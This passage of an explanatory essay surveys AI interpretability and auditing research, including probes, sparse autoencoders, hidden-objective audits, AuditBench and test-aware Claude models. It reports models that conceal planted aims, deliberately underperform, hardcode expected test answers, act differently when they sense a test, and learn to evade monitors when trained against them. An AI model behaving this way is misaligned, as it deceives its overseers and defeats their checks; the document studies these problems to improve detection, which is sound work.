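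Some of Soares's readers went further and said that understanding grows through engineering. One pointed to the Wright brothers, who learned about lift by testing wings rather than waiting for a theory. The same reader described an experiment that trained one language model using another as its judge. The judge answered yes or no to a question about each text, and was slightly more likely to answer yes if the text contained the word "yes". The trained model became a little more agreeable, then started its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else. Seeing this led the reader to several remedies, including averaging the model's weights with its weights from before the training and, more ambitiously, rewarding good intermediate steps as well as the result.

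This is a good example of learning from failure without a theory of minds, but the failure was harmless and obvious. Soares worries about a model that gives no sign of trouble until it has real power, and experimenters can't learn from that failure if it leaves them unable to try again.

### How researchers read a network

In Mounk and Bau's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau reduces interpretability research to two questions: what information a network contains and what it uses that information for. He says neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals from a network in minutes.

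Occasionally researchers succeed completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and to combine the angles using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The network, which nobody had taught trigonometry, favoured the answer *c* that made cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) largest for several values of *w*, which happens when *c* is correct. The researchers checked their account by removing parts of the network's activity, and its performance changed as they expected. This is a full mechanistic theory, but of a network that could do only one kind of sum.

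For language models, the simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the network's activity, a long list of numbers, as it processes many texts about cats and about other things, then look for a direction in which the two sets of recordings differ. Such methods can find information that a model won't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal something it had inferred about the user, but its internals showed strong signals that the user was female.

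A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. To find the rest, researchers first tried to give every neuron a meaning, but many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations. From 2023, researchers tried to separate these with sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activity as

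*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and nearly all the *a*'s are zero at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early excitement faded. Different teams got different features from the same model, and one that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to text with no obvious connection.

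In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English. The tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two copies of the model. One writes a description *t* of the activity *h*, and the other tries to reconstruct *h* from *t* alone. Training reduces the error ‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖², where *R*(*t*) is the reconstruction, so the descriptions come to convey more of what was in *h*. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

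In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than people had thought. One well-known neuron responded to fox faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces but not to a snail's shell. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could explain only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything* reports his estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, and warns that the old and new percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

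Nanda, who now leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, was not convinced that this would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when another neuron is also active, much as knowing every word in a language isn't enough to understand a sentence.

Interpretability also faces a version of Soares's second obstacle, because a sham explanation can look like a real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If a scan tests 8,000 spots and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active by accident, about eight will look active even in a dead fish. The paper reports that several popular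 interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Researchers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained network and checking whether it finds just as much.

### Searching for planted aims

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model helps by giving it an aim and asking other people to find that aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about quirks in the automatic graders used in training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks, including some it had no practice with, and further training taught it to conceal this aim.

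Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. This gives some support for giving investigators more than chat access. It isn't clear evidence for interpretability, though, because the successful teams could also search the training documents, which described the quirks in plain English.

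In a British experiment the same year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Talking to the models wasn't enough, because they could imitate weaker models convincingly. Probes of the models' internals looked more promising, but the team that built the models found ways to defeat the probes. Briefly training each model on a correct answer was the most dependable way to reveal hidden ability, although it could also make other models appear to have been underperforming deliberately.

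Human auditors can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI auditor and built 56 models to test it on. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it further not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually got one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

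| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Finishing answers that someone else began, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing the internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

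The three best tools all work without using the model's internals. The tool in the last row changes the model's internal activity, and it made the audits worse because models often output false confessions, which the auditor then spent time investigating.

Other tools that use a model's internals helped with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

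Tools for examining a model's internals often found clues that the auditor failed to use. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked up features about programming problems and their input formats, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered this behaviour. A more capable auditor might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because narrow training leaves readable traces in a network.

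The ranking depends partly on how much the models' outputs reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often models' outputs mentioned their planted bias and how often an auditor identified it without access to the models' internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditors who could read internal activity as English did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the training data that the winning teams had in 2025.

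Examining a model's internals can also show that an apparent fix has failed. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers, and then check that it fails a test on the subject. But a model can fail the test whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained in this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. For detecting harmful text, however, the neurons they picked usually did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, which requires no understanding of how the network works.

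### Models that recognise a test

The mock dictator's good behaviour is weak evidence because he knows he is being tested. Language models often detect tests too. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at detecting tests and chose the most ethical option when it did.

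Anthropic's researchers found a direction *v* in the model's activity that went with awareness of being tested, and subtracted some of it:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. With its awareness reduced, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Repeating the original tests would never have produced that figure.

Newer models may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 faced the blackmail dilemma, refused, and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but Anthropic's translation of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, but in most of them the model almost never expressed it.

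A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect what it does. The Decoder also reports on a study of other models by OpenAI and Apollo Research. In that study, covert misconduct became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts.

Subtracting *v* is a small version of what Soares wanted researchers to do, which was to put a mind into the state it would be in if the situation were real. The subtraction required only rough knowledge of one direction in the network. But a model that no longer notices a test isn't the same as a model that has noticed it could take control of something important. Nobody has observed a model in that second state, so nobody can check whether a laboratory imitation of it is accurate. The subtraction may also miss some of the model's awareness of being tested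 or disturb something else, in which case even the 8% could be wrong.

### From full explanation to useful tools

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, which could check a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power before anyone used it. He thought researchers might achieve this within five to ten years, but feared that extremely capable AI could arrive in as little as two. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

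Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction that December. It had aimed to explain networks almost completely, a goal that Nanda and colleagues wrote still felt "far out of reach". They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how well the features reconstructed a network's activity. In hindsight, they couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. They learned faster when they tried practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The team decided to choose safety problems on current models and use whichever method solved them, even if it didn't explain how the model worked.

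Nanda had been moving towards this view for some time. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he can't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

Critics thought the team was giving up too early. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that people who demand results within ten years won't make such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the new approach "quietly broken", though it acknowledges that the old one, which is slow and has no definite benefit, is hard to argue for when people expect dangerous systems soon. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and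 that these could greatly reduce the risk even if nobody "solves" alignment.

Anthropic confirmed a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

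The shift didn't happen because looking inside models had become less important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Reading what a model writes has been one of the easiest ways to catch it misbehaving. If models write out less of their reasoning, outside methods may lose some of the advantage they had in AuditBench.

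### How far partial insight goes

Soares wanted a theory that could predict how a mind will behave in a situation it has never been in. Nobody has anything like this for a large language model. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* says that a full understanding could in principle show that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, but that it is unclear what overall plan partial tools would belong to, beyond making other methods work somewhat better.

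Inspecting a model's internals is usually defended as one layer of protection among several. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts that such inspection can't support very confident conclusions but still recommends it alongside other safeguards. Suppose an audit of behaviour misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and so does an inspection of its internals. If the two fail independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. If whatever deceives one also deceives the other, the figure could be close to 20%. Engineers once made the mistake of assuming that separately written programs would fail independently. In AuditBench, the tools for inspecting internals also failed on the models that were hardest to catch from outside, which gives some reason to worry that the two methods share weaknesses.

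Whether 4% is good enough depends on whether people could still correct the model after a miss. If they could, partial tools are well worth having. Researchers have already used them to correct a misleading test result and to find knowledge that a model only seemed to have forgotten. Soares's demand for a theory is much stronger when people couldn't correct the model, although he says a new theory might fail in that case too.

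Developers can also make these tools less reliable by training against them. If a developer trains a model until a monitor no longer detects signs of deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive in a way the monitor can't detect, because the training rewards either change. To keep the monitor informative, the developer has to leave its readings out of training and use them to find out what went wrong.
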